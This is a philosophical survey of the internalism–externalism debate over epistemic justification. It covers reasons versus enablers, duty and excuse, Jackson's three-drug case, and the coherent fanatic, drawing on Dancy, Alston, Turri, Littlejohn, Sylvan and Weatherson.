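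The second is about suspending judgement. Nevil has no view on whether there is unnecessary suffering in the world. He believes that God exists only if there is none, so he also suspends judgement about whether God exists. Then a blow on the head makes him believe there is unnecessary suffering, and he concludes that God doesn't exist. The same two propositions are involved before and after the blow, but it would be strange if exactly the same reasons had led him first to suspend judgement and then to disbelieve. Turri can say that the reasons changed because Nevil's attitude to one of the propositions changed.

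Dancy's distinction suggests an answer. If a proposition can be someone's reason only when he believes it, Nevil's reasons did change, because at first he didn't believe there was unnecessary suffering. Dancy would still have to explain why Nevil suspended judgement, and the natural explanation is that it was unclear whether there was such suffering. Turri thinks this misdescribes what suspending judgement is like, because it replaces a distinct attitude with a belief about what is unclear.

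Turri's main positive argument is about what we need to know to understand someone's reason. Barry has the experience of seeing a bear in his yard, takes it at face value, and believes there is a bear there. Once we know this, we understand Barry's reason. If he lacked the relevant mental states, nothing outside him could be his reason, because people can't base beliefs on things they are unaware of. Turri concludes that the best explanation is that the mental states *are* the reasons, and that adding facts or propositions is superfluous. However, we can't usefully describe Barry's experience without saying that it is of a bear. So when we learn about the state, we also learn what Barry took to be the case, and the argument doesn't establish which of the two is his reason.

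Turri also considers the suggestion that beliefs only enable other things to be reasons. He replies that it is normally odd to ask why an enabling condition holds. If someone says that a fire destroyed Belle's belongings, we might ask why there was a fire, but not why there was oxygen in her flat. By contrast, if a woman believes that Tiger Woods will sink a putt because he is so good at putting, it is natural to ask why she believes he is good at it. Turri infers that her belief about his skill isn't merely an enabling condition.

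This test is clever, but the question about Woods may be a request for evidence that he is good at putting. We ask why she believes it because we want to know whether it is true, as we should expect if her reason is the supposed fact about Woods. By contrast, it would usually be odd to ask how she came to have beliefs about golf at all.

Turri has a better reply to Dancy's argument that psychologism makes it impossible to believe for a good reason. He points out that a reason needn't contain everything that makes it good. If the woman's experience of a rectangular surface reliably indicates that there is one, it may be a good reason to believe so, even though its reliability depends partly on the lighting and the laws of nature, which are not in her mind. Turri uses the same point against BonJour's complaint that externalists allow people to have reasons that are outside their grasp. Externalists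 can say that all our reasons are mental states, and that only the quality of those reasons depends on facts we may be unaware of. So psychologism about reasons doesn't imply internalism about justification.

The opposite view about reasons does threaten mentalism, one kind of internalism. If the traveller's reason is a fact about a piece of paper, and that reason helps to justify his belief, his justification depends on something outside his mind. Turri points out that mentalism would then be false. The two original travellers don't illustrate this, because both their timetables list a 9.15 train. A third traveller could, if his timetable listed a 9.45 train but a smudge made the 4 look exactly like a 1. His mind might be just like theirs, but the fact they rely on wouldn't exist in his case.

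Schnee (2010), in *Justification, Reasons and Truth*, welcomes a result of this kind. He thinks the dispute between internalists and externalists has lasted so long because both sides assume that mental states determine a person's reasons. Suppose your neighbour is away with her cat. You see the cat on her fence and conclude that she is back. In another version, you see a realistic cardboard cat that ornithologists have put there to study goldfinches. If your reason is the same in both versions, it seems to be your experience, which you could have however unlikely it was that your neighbour had returned. Justification by reasons would then have no connection to truth. Schnee proposes instead that your reason in the first version is the fact that the cat is on the fence, which makes it likely that she is back.

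The solution is attractive when the cat is real, but your belief also seems justified when the cat is cardboard, and in that case that fact isn't available. Turri's reply to Dancy provides another way to connect reasons with truth, as does Alston's requirement that grounds be adequate.

Alston thought that his theory could take either mental states or the believed facts as grounds. For the first two travellers, the verdict is the same either way. We can ask how likely a 9.15 train is given that the timetable lists one, or given that a traveller justifiably believes that it lists one. The second probability will usually be slightly lower, because people occasionally misread timetables.

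The two versions differ about the third traveller. If grounds are mental states, he has one, and it is probably adequate, since such beliefs about timetables are nearly always correct. If grounds are facts, he has no such ground. His ground could instead be the fact that the timetable *looks* as if it lists a 9.15 train, or Alston could allow false propositions to be grounds. Allowing false propositions keeps Alston's verdict and fits what the traveller would say if asked for his reason.

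## Dancy's proposal to reconcile the two sides

In his 1992 paper *Externalism for Internalists*, Dancy applied both of his distinctions to the dispute about justification, several years before he defended them at length in books. He included the paper in *Practical Thought* (2021), a selection of his essays.

Dancy aimed to make progress in meta-ethics and meta-epistemology at once. He starts from internalism as the view that only facts the agent believes are relevant to justification. An extreme externalist allows facts the agent is entirely unaware of to be relevant, while an extreme internalist allows only what is internal to the believer's perspective. Dancy also considers more moderate views, such as Alston's. He concludes that we can make progress only if we distinguish reasons, or justifiers, from enablers, and motivating reasons from the states that enable them to motivate. He thinks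 these distinctions let us bring our meta-ethics and meta-epistemology together.

Ethics and epistemology may have arrived at different views of justification because their usual examples differ. When asked why we should help a woman in trouble, most of us mention her trouble, which is a fact about her. Epistemologists explaining what justifies a belief often mention an experience or another belief, which is a state of the believer. But the same consideration can be a reason for both action and belief. If a timetable lists a train at 9.15, that is a traveller's reason for believing that there is one, and also for being on the platform by ten past nine. It would be strange if this reason were a fact when it supports his action and a mental state when it supports his belief.

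We can use Dancy's terms to reconstruct the reconciliation in two ways, though his own account may differ from both. On what we can call the *facts version*, the reasons are facts in the world, and the person's believing them is an enabler. On the *grounds version*, the reasons are grounds that the person can find by reflection, and the reliability of those grounds is an enabler.

### Facts in the world as reasons

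On the facts version, the traveller's reason is the fact that the timetable lists a 9.15 train. His belief that it does enables the fact to be *his* reason, since he couldn't rely on a fact he had never noticed, but the belief is not a second reason. This version combines the externalist view that reasons are part of the world with the internalist requirement that nothing justifies a person until he is aware of it. It fits Dancy's formulation of internalism, on which the relevant facts can be about anything, as long as the agent believes them.

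Schnee, who also thinks that reasons are facts, says that such a view is meant to meet two demands on a theory of justification. A justified belief must rest on good reasons, and it must be objectively likely to be true. He thinks the reasons themselves should make the belief likely to be true, as facts about the believer's surroundings can.

Both timetables list a 9.15 train and both travellers believe that they do, so they have the same reason to believe there is such a train. If that is enough, both beliefs are justified. Each traveller also walks to the platform at ten past nine, and would explain that the train leaves at 9.15. That is a fact only in the case of the traveller with the current timetable. The other lacks this reason for walking there, just as the petrol drinker lacks the reason that there is gin in his glass. But he has another reason, because the fact that his timetable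 lists the train also favours being there in time. So whether the facts version treats the travellers alike depends on whether we consider only the reason they would give or also the timetable listing behind it.

Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable, and this fact would favour believing what it leads him to believe. But he doesn't believe that he has any such power, so the fact can't be his reason. He does believe that the President is in New York, but that can't be his reason for believing it. On the facts version, then, Norman is not justified, because he is unaware of what counts in favour of his belief. If a doctor tested his power and told him the result, he would acquire a reason.

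The deceived thinker believes that it rained last night because she believes that the streets are wet. There are no wet streets, so she doesn't have this reason, and her belief about the rain is not justified. At most she has a motivating reason, a falsehood that she takes to favour her belief. A defender could point out that the streets do seem wet to her, and that this fact may favour believing that they are. She would then have some justification, but her reasons would differ from ours, and ours would presumably be better.

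One of Feldman and Conee's examples shows how much depends on facts about how things seem. Hilary is a brain in a vat whose captors recently took him from a normal life. He believes that he ate oatmeal for breakfast yesterday, because they have given him an artificial memory of it. In one version, the memory is faint, and oatmeal strikes him as a distasteful breakfast that he can't imagine choosing. In the other, the memory is vivid, and oatmeal seems a typical breakfast for him. His belief is false in both versions but seems much better justified in the second. No fact about the breakfast can explain the difference, because there was no such breakfast. A defender of the facts version has to say that the reason is the fact that his memory is vivid. But this is a fact about Hilary's mind, and the facts version was meant to find reasons outside the mind.

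Perception is a difficulty for the facts version even when nobody is being deceived. Alston was willing to count either beliefs or the facts believed as grounds, but he points out in a note that this choice doesn't arise for experience, which he doesn't regard as an attitude to a proposition. When someone believes that the streets are wet because they look wet, no believed fact can take the place of the experience, so the experience itself has to be the ground. If Alston is right, the facts version works for beliefs inferred from other beliefs, but the beliefs people start from need a different account.

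### Accessible grounds as reasons

The grounds version can begin with experience, and Alston's theory is the obvious model for it. The traveller's reason is something he can notice by reflection, such as how the timetable looks to him. Its reliability as a sign of when trains leave, which Alston calls its adequacy, is an enabler. Alston required access to grounds but not to their adequacy. He appealed to the practice of answering challenges, but that practice doesn't clearly support treating the two differently. Dancy's distinction suggests another justification for doing so, which is that people need access to what counts in favour of their beliefs but not to what allows it to count.

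A critic may suspect that reliability is an unstated premise in the traveller's reasoning. Dancy rejects a similar suggestion about ethics in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism. If someone says that an act is stealing and therefore wrong, we could treat this as a short argument with the hidden premise that stealing is always wrong, but Dancy thinks the speaker may simply be stating the reason against the act. Likewise, a traveller who says that there is a 9.15 train because the timetable lists one may not be relying on any general claim about timetables.

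In *Epistemic Norms*, Pollock (1987) gives another reason not to treat the rules of reasoning as extra premises. If people had to consult a rule before reasoning, they would first need justified beliefs that the rule was correct and that it applied to their situation. To justify those beliefs, they would have to consult further rules, and so on without end.

Pollock thinks that reasoning is more like riding a bicycle. A beginner learns to turn the handlebars right when the bicycle leans right, and soon does it without thinking. The automatic systems in the rider's brain can't directly detect whether the bicycle is leaning, so they respond to sensations of balance from the inner ear or to the rider's thought that it is leaning. Similarly, we can learn to make an inference only when we *think* it is reliable, but we can't learn to make it only when it actually is. Pollock takes this to refute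 any theory on which the rules we reason by include reliability itself as a condition.

A defender of the grounds version can agree with Pollock about the rules and say that the rider acts on the sensation, which is worth acting on because his inner ear is healthy. A defender of the facts version could say instead that he turns because the bicycle is leaning, and that the sensation only enables him to respond to that fact.

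Whether both travellers are justified depends on how we describe the enabler. If the enabler is that posted timetables are mostly right, both are justified, but if it is that this particular timetable is current, only one of them is.

Norman has no ground for his belief, so there is nothing for his reliability to enable. Similarly, being strong and having a free afternoon gives a man no reason to do anything if nobody needs his help. Norman is therefore unjustified on the grounds version, as he is on the facts version. But if he noticed a tingle whenever his power was working and relied on it, his reliability would make the tingle a reason for his belief, and he would be justified.

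The deceived thinker has the same grounds as we do, but they are not reliable in her world. If they need to be reliable there, they aren't reasons at all, and she isn't justified. This verdict is harsh because a consideration without its enabler has no force, so her experience of a tree would give her no more reason to believe in a tree than in an elephant.

We could soften the verdict by treating reliability as what Dancy calls an intensifier, which strengthens a reason that exists anyway. This role suits reliability, which comes in degrees. The deceived thinker would then have some reason to believe in the tree, though a weaker one than ours, and Hilary's vivid memory could be a better reason than his faint one. Alternatively, we could measure reliability in normal surroundings instead of the deceived thinker's, as Goldman did for a time. She would then be fully justified, but we would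 lose the connection with truth that attracted many people to externalism.

### The objection from internal duplicates

If internalism is the thesis that justification supervenes on internal facts, both versions seem to leave externalism true:

1. For a person to be justified in a certain belief, some condition outside the mind must hold.
2. Two people can be alike internally although the condition holds for only one of them.
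3. If neither has any other sufficient justification for the belief, only the person for whom the condition holds is justified.
4. So two people can be alike internally but differ in justification.

On the grounds version, the enabler is the external condition, whereas on the facts version it is a belief, and so internal. On the facts version, the reason can be missing instead. For example, the traveller whose smudged timetable really lists a 9.45 train has the same beliefs as the others, but the fact he thinks he is relying on doesn't exist.

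Justification depends on the outside condition whether we call it a reason or an enabler, so the label doesn't affect the argument. Treating reliability as an intensifier doesn't help either, because Feldman and Conee require people who are mentally alike to be justified to the same *extent*. They say that internalists oppose "any justification-determining role for plainly external factors", and their examples include the general accuracy of the mechanism that produces a belief.

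Some enablers don't cause this problem. An enabler can be internal, such as having no belief that the timetable is a hoax. Or it can hold in every possible situation, so that it never distinguishes one person from another.

An exchange over an argument of Goldman's shows why enablers of this last kind are harmless. Goldman (2009) argued that even internalist theories rely on something external. Suppose that a headache justifies a woman in believing that she has one. There must then be a correct rule that permits the belief, and a rule's correctness doesn't depend on anybody's mind. So something external helps to explain why she is justified. In *An Insubstantial Externalism*, Barceló Aspeitia (2011) replies that the same reasoning would prove that a compact disc isn't intrinsically round. The disc is round because every point on its edge is equally far from its centre. This explains its shape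 only because anything with such an edge is round, and that general truth doesn't depend on the disc. Yet the disc's shape is clearly intrinsic. Barceló Aspeitia suggests that internalism requires only that justification supervene on the person's intrinsic properties.

The reply succeeds because the general truth about roundness couldn't have been false, so two discs with the same kind of edge can't differ in shape. Internalists can likewise accept a rule of justification as an enabler if it is correct in every possible situation. But externalists also want to include enablers that could have been false, such as the fact that a railway replaces its old timetables or that eyesight is reliable. Internalists can't accept these without giving up supervenience.

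An internalist who accepts only rules that hold everywhere still has to explain what makes them correct. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, Goldman argues that internalists have no adequate answer and concludes that only externalism remains. Pollock, an internalist, thinks the most telling objection to existing internalist theories is that they list rules without systematically explaining why they are correct.

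One way to fill this gap is to keep rules that mention only internal states but judge which are correct by how well they lead to the truth, as Goldman's two-stage theory can. This seems to suit Dancy's distinction, since the internal states would be the reasons and the rule's success would be an enabler. However, Pollock classifies a view of this kind as a form of externalism, which he calls "norm externalism". If a rule is correct only where it leads to the truth, it can be correct in one person's world and incorrect in a duplicate's, so the two can differ in justification.

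### What internalists would keep

Internalists could give up the supervenience thesis and limit their claim to what *justifies* a belief. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines mentalism as the thesis that what ultimately justifies any belief is some mental state of the believer. The grounds version is compatible with this thesis, since it holds that reliability enables a mental state to justify a belief but doesn't itself justify anything. The facts version is incompatible with it, because the justifier is then usually a fact outside the mind. Internalists who accept the facts version are left with only the weaker claim that a fact can't justify a person's belief unless the person is aware of it.

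In Dancy's terms, the narrower thesis is about resultance, the relation between a feature and whatever makes a thing have it, not supervenience. Strandberg objects that Dancy explains resultance only in words such as "make" and "because", which are the words we wanted to understand, and admits he can't explain it further. Strandberg proposes looking instead for the smallest set of features that guarantees the result. If we apply this to the traveller on the grounds version, the set has to include the reliability of timetables, because without it his ground doesn't guarantee that he is justified. An external condition would then be part of what makes his belief justified. To resist this, an internalist has to defend Dancy's view that what makes something so needn't guarantee it.

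An internalist who accepts the grounds version can deny having given up internalism. Perhaps the supervenience thesis was only an attempt to state precisely the idea that we should judge people by what they have to go on, and it overstated that idea. On the grounds version, people who are alike internally always have the same things to go on, even if those things are good reasons for only one of them. Norman isn't justified because he has nothing to go on, so the narrower thesis still rules out pure externalism, the real target of BonJour's example.

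Externalists can reply by considering someone for whom the enabler is missing. Suppose a visitor arrives in a country where most timetables are out of date. He has no reason to suspect this, reads one carefully, and concludes that his train leaves at 9.15. On the grounds version he isn't justified, and he couldn't discover this by reflection. Internalists have always objected to verdicts of this kind, and it is hard to see why their objection should be weaker when the visitor lacks an enabler rather than a reason. If they accept the verdict, they have little left to disagree with Alston about. Nor would they disagree with Turri, who thinks that our reasons are always mental states but that their quality can depend on facts outside the mind.

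How much internalists would have to give up therefore depends on why they are internalists. Those persuaded by the case of Norman can accept either version without giving up much, since he lacks a reason on both. Those who think the deceived thinker is exactly as justified as we are need the supervenience thesis, and can't accept either version unless reliability in her own world stops mattering. Similarly, in the case of action, anyone who thinks the petrol drinker is as justified as the man who drinks real gin will object to the facts version for the same reason as to ordinary externalism, because both rely on a difference that neither man could have noticed.

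## Duty, ignorance and excuse in action and belief

When someone like the petrol drinker acts on a reasonable mistake, moral philosophers usually ask what he ought to have done. Their answers matter to epistemology because many epistemologists explain justification in terms of duty. These epistemologists hold that a justified belief is one a person can hold without breaking any rule about what to believe. If our duties depended only on our own perspective, this account of justification would lead directly to internalism.

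### A doctor with three drugs

In Frank Jackson's example, which has become the standard test, a doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Suppose that drug B is the cure. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, distinguishes three views about such cases. Objectivists think the right action is the one that would actually have the best results, so Jill ought to prescribe B. Prospectivists think it is the one that would be rational given her unavoidable ignorance, so she ought to prescribe A. Subjectivists think it depends on what she believes would be right. The last two views agree about Jill because she has judged her evidence well, but they can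 disagree in other cases. *Living with Uncertainty*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Michael Zimmerman, describes a version in which one drug is in fact best for John, Jill believes that a second is best, and her evidence favours the third.

To compare options, prospectivists usually multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The moral philosopher Fred Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, uses illustrative values of 100 for a complete cure, 75 for the result of the safe drug, −50 for leaving John untreated and −100 for his death. (He is not the Richard Feldman who wrote with Conee.) If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, the expected values are:

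- Drug A: 1 × 75 = 75
- Drug B: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0
- Drug C: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0
- No drug: 1 × −50 = −50

Drug A has by far the highest expected value, although Jill is certain that it isn't the best drug. If her evidence gave B a probability *p* of being the cure, B's expected value would be 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 75 only if *p* is more than 0.875. This threshold depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, and −100 seems far too mild for killing someone who has a skin complaint. If we put his death at −1,000, *p* has to be more than about 0.977.

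Most people agree that Jill should prescribe A. *Living with Uncertainty*, Littlejohn's critical notice of Zimmerman's book, explains how Zimmerman turns this into an argument against objectivism. Someone who claims to be an objectivist would also prescribe A, knowing that it isn't the best drug. But a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. So if this person is conscientious, she doesn't believe that prescribing A is wrong overall, and she isn't really an objectivist.

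Ordinary uncertainty doesn't cause this problem. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* points out, a doctor who withholds a drug because she can't tell whether it is best for her patient doesn't know what objectivism requires, so she isn't doing something she believes to be wrong. Jill, by contrast, knows that objectivism forbids her to prescribe A.

Littlejohn suggests that an objectivist could take "Jill ought to prescribe A" to mean that she ought to do so *given that* she can't tell the other two drugs apart. Similarly, a teacher who thinks a student should go into law, but knows she won't, may tell her that she ought to choose a highly ranked graduate programme in philosophy. Littlejohn admits that it is hard to see what a principled objectivism of this kind would look like, but argues that prospectivists have much the same problem.

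In Littlejohn's example, a doctor has a safe drug, and her old statistics professor brings her two more, one that cures quickly and one that kills slowly. He will tell her which one cures if she solves a puzzle. Alphatown supplies 40 per cent of some widgets, and 3 per cent of its widgets are defective. Betaville supplies the other 60 per cent, and 6 per cent of its widgets are defective. She must find the probability that a defective widget comes from Betaville. If she gets this wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. She answers 75 per cent, and he names a drug.

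The doctor's answer is right, because defective widgets from Betaville make up 3.6 per cent of the total and those from Alphatown 1.2 per cent. Her evidence therefore shows which drug cures, and prescribing it is the best option given that evidence. But if she is bad at arithmetic, she should surely prescribe the safe drug anyway. Zimmerman could count her doubts about her arithmetic as part of her evidence, but Littlejohn worries that overconfident doctors would then have a duty to take risks that they shouldn't take.

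Feldman similarly points out that a real Jill could choose from at least 24,000 drugs, each with innumerable possible outcomes, so she could hardly work out the expected values. If objectivism fails because people often can't tell what it requires, so does prospectivism. Mason accepts that prospectivism doesn't always guide people and defends it on other grounds. On her view, the standard is what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances, and morality requires us to take account of uncertainty where we can.

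Some of our judgements also favour objectivism. Suppose a colleague who knows that B is the cure tells Jill, "You should give him B." This seems true and seems to contradict Jill's view that she should give him A. A prospectivist can say that the advice gives Jill new evidence, which changes what she ought to do. But the colleague seems right even if she knows that Jill will ignore her.

### The same distinction for beliefs

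Alston applied distinctions of this kind to belief in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985). He starts with a host who has a duty to make a guest feel welcome. The host fulfils it *objectively* if the guest does feel welcome, *subjectively* if the host does what he believes will make the guest feel welcome, and *cognitively*, in Alston's term, if the host does what he is justified in believing will have this effect. Alston adds a *motivational* version, since a host might do the right things merely to amuse himself.

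Suppose our only duty about belief is to believe nothing without adequate evidence. Then someone is objectively justified if he has adequate evidence, subjectively justified if he believes he has it, and cognitively justified if he is justified in believing he has it. A visitor who relies on a train timetable in a country where most timetables are out of date may be cognitively but not objectively justified. His evidence is inadequate, but he has no reason to suspect this, so he is presumably justified in thinking it adequate.

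Alston thinks the concept of justification as doing one's duty is mainly about freedom from blame, and so is cognitive rather than objective. We could hardly blame the visitor, because as far as he can tell he has done everything right. This brings the duty concept close to internalism. But the account can't be complete, because the definition of cognitive justification itself uses the word "justified".

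Beliefs can raise a problem with the same structure as Jill's. Suppose a woman has tossed a coin into a box and hasn't looked at it. She knows that either "It landed heads" or "It landed tails" is true, so believing one of them would be best if all that mattered was having true beliefs. But she should believe neither. If a true belief is worth 1, a false one −3 and suspending judgement 0, the expected value of either belief is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −3) = −1. Suspending judgement, with an expected value of 0, corresponds to prescribing the safe drug.

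But an externalist doesn't have to say that she ought to believe the truth about the coin. The rules externalists usually propose only *forbid* beliefs, such as false ones or ones that don't amount to knowledge, and suspending judgement breaks no rule of this kind. Zimmerman's argument depends on a conscientious person knowingly doing what the objective view forbids, so it doesn't work against these rules.

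### From duty to internalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument from duty roughly as follows:

1. If two people are alike internally and form the same beliefs in the same ways, either both fulfil their duties about belief or neither does.
2. A person has justification for a belief when she can hold it without failing in these duties.
3. So two people who are alike internally have justification for the same beliefs.

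Alston rejects premise 2 because he thinks we can have a duty to believe or not believe something only if we can do so at will. A man who sees a car coming down the street can't decide to believe that the street is empty. Nor can we decide to disbelieve most of what we learn from perception, other people and simple reasoning. Alston doubts that we ever have this kind of control over our beliefs.

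People can control their beliefs indirectly, by looking for more evidence or trying to correct their prejudices, and perhaps their duties are only to do things like this. But someone can meet these duties and still believe something for bad reasons. A man who grew up in an isolated community may accept its traditions about witchcraft without hesitation and have no access to anything that would correct them. If he has done all he could, he has not failed in any duty, yet many philosophers deny that his beliefs are justified.

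Another reply is that duties about belief don't require control by the will. We criticise people for ignoring evidence, and it may be enough that they are capable of responding to it. A man who sees the car can't choose what to believe, but his belief differs from a sneeze because he would give it up if he learned that the car was a reflection. This seems a reasonable account of why it makes sense to criticise beliefs. It doesn't show that the duties are internal, since people also respond to things outside their minds, such as cars.

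Externalists can therefore keep the language of duty and reject premise 1. It isn't clear that people who are alike internally always have the same moral or legal duties. Legal philosophers, for instance, disagree about someone who uses force against a merely apparent threat but is internally just like someone who faces a real attacker. Some think he is justified too, while others think he only has an excuse.

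Littlejohn (2018), in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*, uses the idea of duty to argue *for* externalism. He says that justification is "simply a matter of conforming to norms", and that some norms of belief have conditions outside the mind. One candidate is a rule against believing what we don't know. It explains why someone with a ticket in a large lottery shouldn't believe outright that the ticket has lost, however likely that is, since she doesn't know that it has. Internalists reply that a suitable rule requiring *rational* belief would explain this equally well, so the lottery doesn't settle which kind of rule is correct.

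### Excuses

Internalists can also argue from blame:

1. If two people are alike internally and form the same beliefs in the same ways, one is blameless only if the other is.
2. If we can't blame either of them, neither has failed in a duty about belief.
3. A person has justification for a belief when she can hold it without failing in these duties.
4. So two people who are alike internally have justification for the same beliefs.

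Someone who thinks that Sally is still to blame for trusting a bad source about broccoli will reject premise 1. Externalists such as Littlejohn and Williamson more often reject premise 2. They point out that both a justification and an excuse can protect a person from blame, but only someone who has broken a rule needs an excuse. On their view, the deceived thinker breaks a rule of belief but has an excellent excuse.

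Calling the deceived thinker merely blameless seems to give her too little credit, because a sleepwalker is blameless too, and she reasons well. Kurt Sylvan's *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* answers this objection with the legal philosopher John Gardner's account of excuses. In Gardner's example, someone strays onto the set of an action film without realising it and defends himself. He has every reason to *believe* that he has a reason to defend himself, but he has no reason to defend himself. His excuse is that he responded sensibly to misleading appearances, so in offering it he claims to be rational and responsible, whereas the sleepwalker denies responsibility.

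Robert Audi, quoted in *The Externalist's Demon* (Littlejohn 2009), defends the internalist view with a different comparison. He likens someone who believes what a vivid hallucination shows her to a surgeon who skilfully does everything possible but loses the patient. The surgeon should feel regret but not guilt, and need not apologise. When we know what evidence she had, we approve of what she did.

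This is a good description of the surgeon, but the patient's death doesn't show that she should have operated differently. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who removes a healthy kidney because somebody switched the patients' records. We might approve of how she worked but still say that she shouldn't have removed the kidney, which sounds more like an excuse.

Like Bach and Engel, Littlejohn separates whether a *believer* is justified from whether the *belief* is. He argues that we need the distinction anyway to make sense of excuses. He requires more of the belief because he thinks a justification should justify closing a question instead of leaving it open. The traveller with the old timetable stops asking when his train leaves. When he learns that the railway has changed the time, he finds out that he shouldn't have treated the question as settled. Littlejohn concludes that what the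 traveller took to be a justification wasn't one.

An internalist can answer that the traveller was right to stop asking, given what he had read, and that a justification has to meet only the criticisms he could have anticipated. Littlejohn finds this odd, because the traveller wouldn't regard his justification as good if he thought it might leave him wrong about the train. But people often accept justifications they know might fail. Littlejohn's view also has a serious drawback because, as Sylvan notes, he denies that any false belief can be justified.

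### Rational and justified

Some internalists argue from rationality rather than from duty and blame. They hold that two people who are alike internally are equally rational in their beliefs. If rational beliefs are always justified, the two are also equally justified. Stewart Cohen thought the words "rational" and "justified" virtually synonymous, a view that was not unusual among epistemologists. Sylvan quotes Sinan Dogramaci on rationality, justification and reasonableness: "same thing. Use whichever word you like."

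Gibbons gave this position a deeper defence in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that the requirements of rationality are normative in a way that makes rationality inseparable from justification. If we ought to believe what rationality requires, externalists can't treat being rational as a mere consolation for people whose beliefs aren't justified. An internalist must still defend the claim that rationality depends only on internal facts. Someone who shares Gibbons's earlier view about the note on the refrigerator might think that ignoring an obvious note makes a belief irrational as well as unjustified.

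Sylvan points out that moral philosophers don't usually equate the two ideas. If a glass of lemonade contains arsenic, that is a conclusive reason not to drink it, but drinking it isn't irrational if the arsenic is undetectable. Drinking harmless lemonade that appears to contain arsenic may be irrational. Derek Parfit therefore held that rationality consists in responding correctly to *apparent* reasons. T. M. Scanlon used a similar idea against Bernard Williams, who thought that attributing an external reason to someone must involve accusing them of irrationality. Scanlon replied that missing a good reason needn't be irrational if its force isn't apparent.

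Sylvan recommends the same answer to externalists about belief, and adds that we should be no more interested in apparent reasons for their own sake than in apparent wealth. Justification depends only on the real reasons a person possesses, since evidence she has never come across can't justify her belief. A fact she possesses may seem to be a reason without being one, because an enabler is missing. On this account, the visitor who reads a timetable in a country full of outdated ones responds rationally to an apparent reason but may not be justified.

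The comparison with wealth assumes that rationality matters only because it helps us respond to real reasons, which Gibbons would deny. But Sylvan does answer the charge, suggested by Cohen's remark, that externalists invented the distinction to protect their theories from the case of the deceived thinker. Philosophers writing about action drew it for other purposes.

### The coherent fanatic

If justification depends only on a person's perspective, someone with a consistent but hideous moral outlook may seem to have justified beliefs. Imagine a Nazi to whom it seems obvious that he must help to murder his neighbours, and who has no belief or experience that counts against this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that starts from such cases, which runs roughly like this:

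1. If internalism is true, someone could justifiably believe that he is required to do something morally abhorrent.
2. If someone justifiably believes that he is required to do something, he can't be required to do otherwise.
3. So if internalism is true, someone could be justified in doing something morally abhorrent.
4. Nobody could be justified in doing something morally abhorrent.
5. So internalism is false.

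One reply is to reject premise 4 and say that an act might be evil even though it isn't true that the agent ought not to do it. This fits Zimmerman's prospectivism, on which people's duties depend on their evidence about values as well as about ordinary facts. Littlejohn objects with a milder example. A father has to choose between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer, one of which also protects her against a sexually transmitted virus. He counts the extra protection against that vaccine because he wants the risk of disease to deter her from sex before marriage. Littlejohn thinks that the father fails to do what he should, whatever his own views are. If Littlejohn is right, it is hard to judge the Nazi more leniently.

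Another reply is that the fanatic faces a dilemma, since he is required both to act on his belief and not to act on it. This allows us to condemn the murder, but it means he will do wrong whatever he does. It also leaves him with a real requirement to commit murder, which is most of what made the original conclusion unacceptable.

Internalists can instead reject premise 2. People can have justified but false beliefs about trains, and perhaps about their duties too. The fanatic's belief would then be justified, but his action would not. Claire Field has defended this kind of view, which is natural for someone who is an internalist about belief and an externalist about action. But it is awkward for internalists such as Michael Huemer, who holds that rationality can't require different responses in two cases that seem exactly the same to the person. If the fanatic's duty can differ from what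 he justifiably believes it to be, he may be unable to tell what he must do.

The remaining reply is to reject premise 1. Many philosophers think that any body of evidence supports the truths of logic, so nobody can be justified in denying a simple one. Michael Titelbaum and Ralph Wedgwood have suggested that the same may be true of certain principles that an ideal thinker could know without relying on experience. If these include basic moral principles, nobody can justifiably believe that he must murder his neighbours.

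This reply is compatible with internalism as a thesis about duplicates. If murdering one's neighbours for such reasons is wrong in every possible situation, all the fanatic's internal duplicates are also mistaken about it, and internalists can say that none of them is justified. The reply is demanding, because it denies justification to people who have heard nothing but bad moral teaching all their lives. It also does not apply to fanatics whose mistakes are factual. Suppose a man kills his neighbours because forged evidence has convinced him that they are about to massacre his village. He could not learn from any moral principle that the evidence is forged. He is more like the man on the film set, and it is much less obvious that his act could not be justified.

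### Following the correct principles

Weatherson (2019) argues in *Normative Externalism* that, in both ethics and epistemology, what matters is that people follow the correct principles, not that they live up to their own. A fanatic who does what his principles require therefore gains nothing by it. Weatherson argues that the opposite view loses much of its appeal once we consider people whose principles are terrible, or require more risk-taking or aggression than the correct ones do.

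Weatherson also argues that requiring people to live up to their own principles leads to a regress. Suppose that a woman's principle is to do whatever is fairest, and that she misjudges what is fairest in a difficult case. Should she do what she thinks her principle requires, or what it actually requires? If she should do what it actually requires, she may be unable to tell what that is, which was supposed to be the problem with requiring people to follow the correct principles. If she should do what she thinks it requires, the same question arises about this new instruction, since she may also be wrong about what she thinks. He concludes that people ought to follow the correct principles.

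In ethics, the view implies that moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing much less often than many philosophers think, and that we shouldn't treat uncertainty about morality just like uncertainty about facts. Zimmerman treats them alike, and holds that people are not to blame for acting from either kind of ignorance unless the ignorance is their own fault. On Weatherson's view, Jill's ignorance about the drugs can matter in a way that the father's mistake about the value of a vaccine does not. In epistemology, the view affects what people should do when they learn they may have judged their evidence badly, for example because equally well-informed people disagree with them.

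Despite its name, normative externalism doesn't imply externalism about justification. One of the correct principles might be to believe what one's evidence supports, where evidence consists only of mental states. Feldman and Conee could accept this principle and say it applies even to people who have never heard of it or reject it. Weatherson's arguments challenge internalists who think justification depends on a person's own view of how to reason, but not those who think it depends only on the person's mental states.

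### Where acting and believing differ

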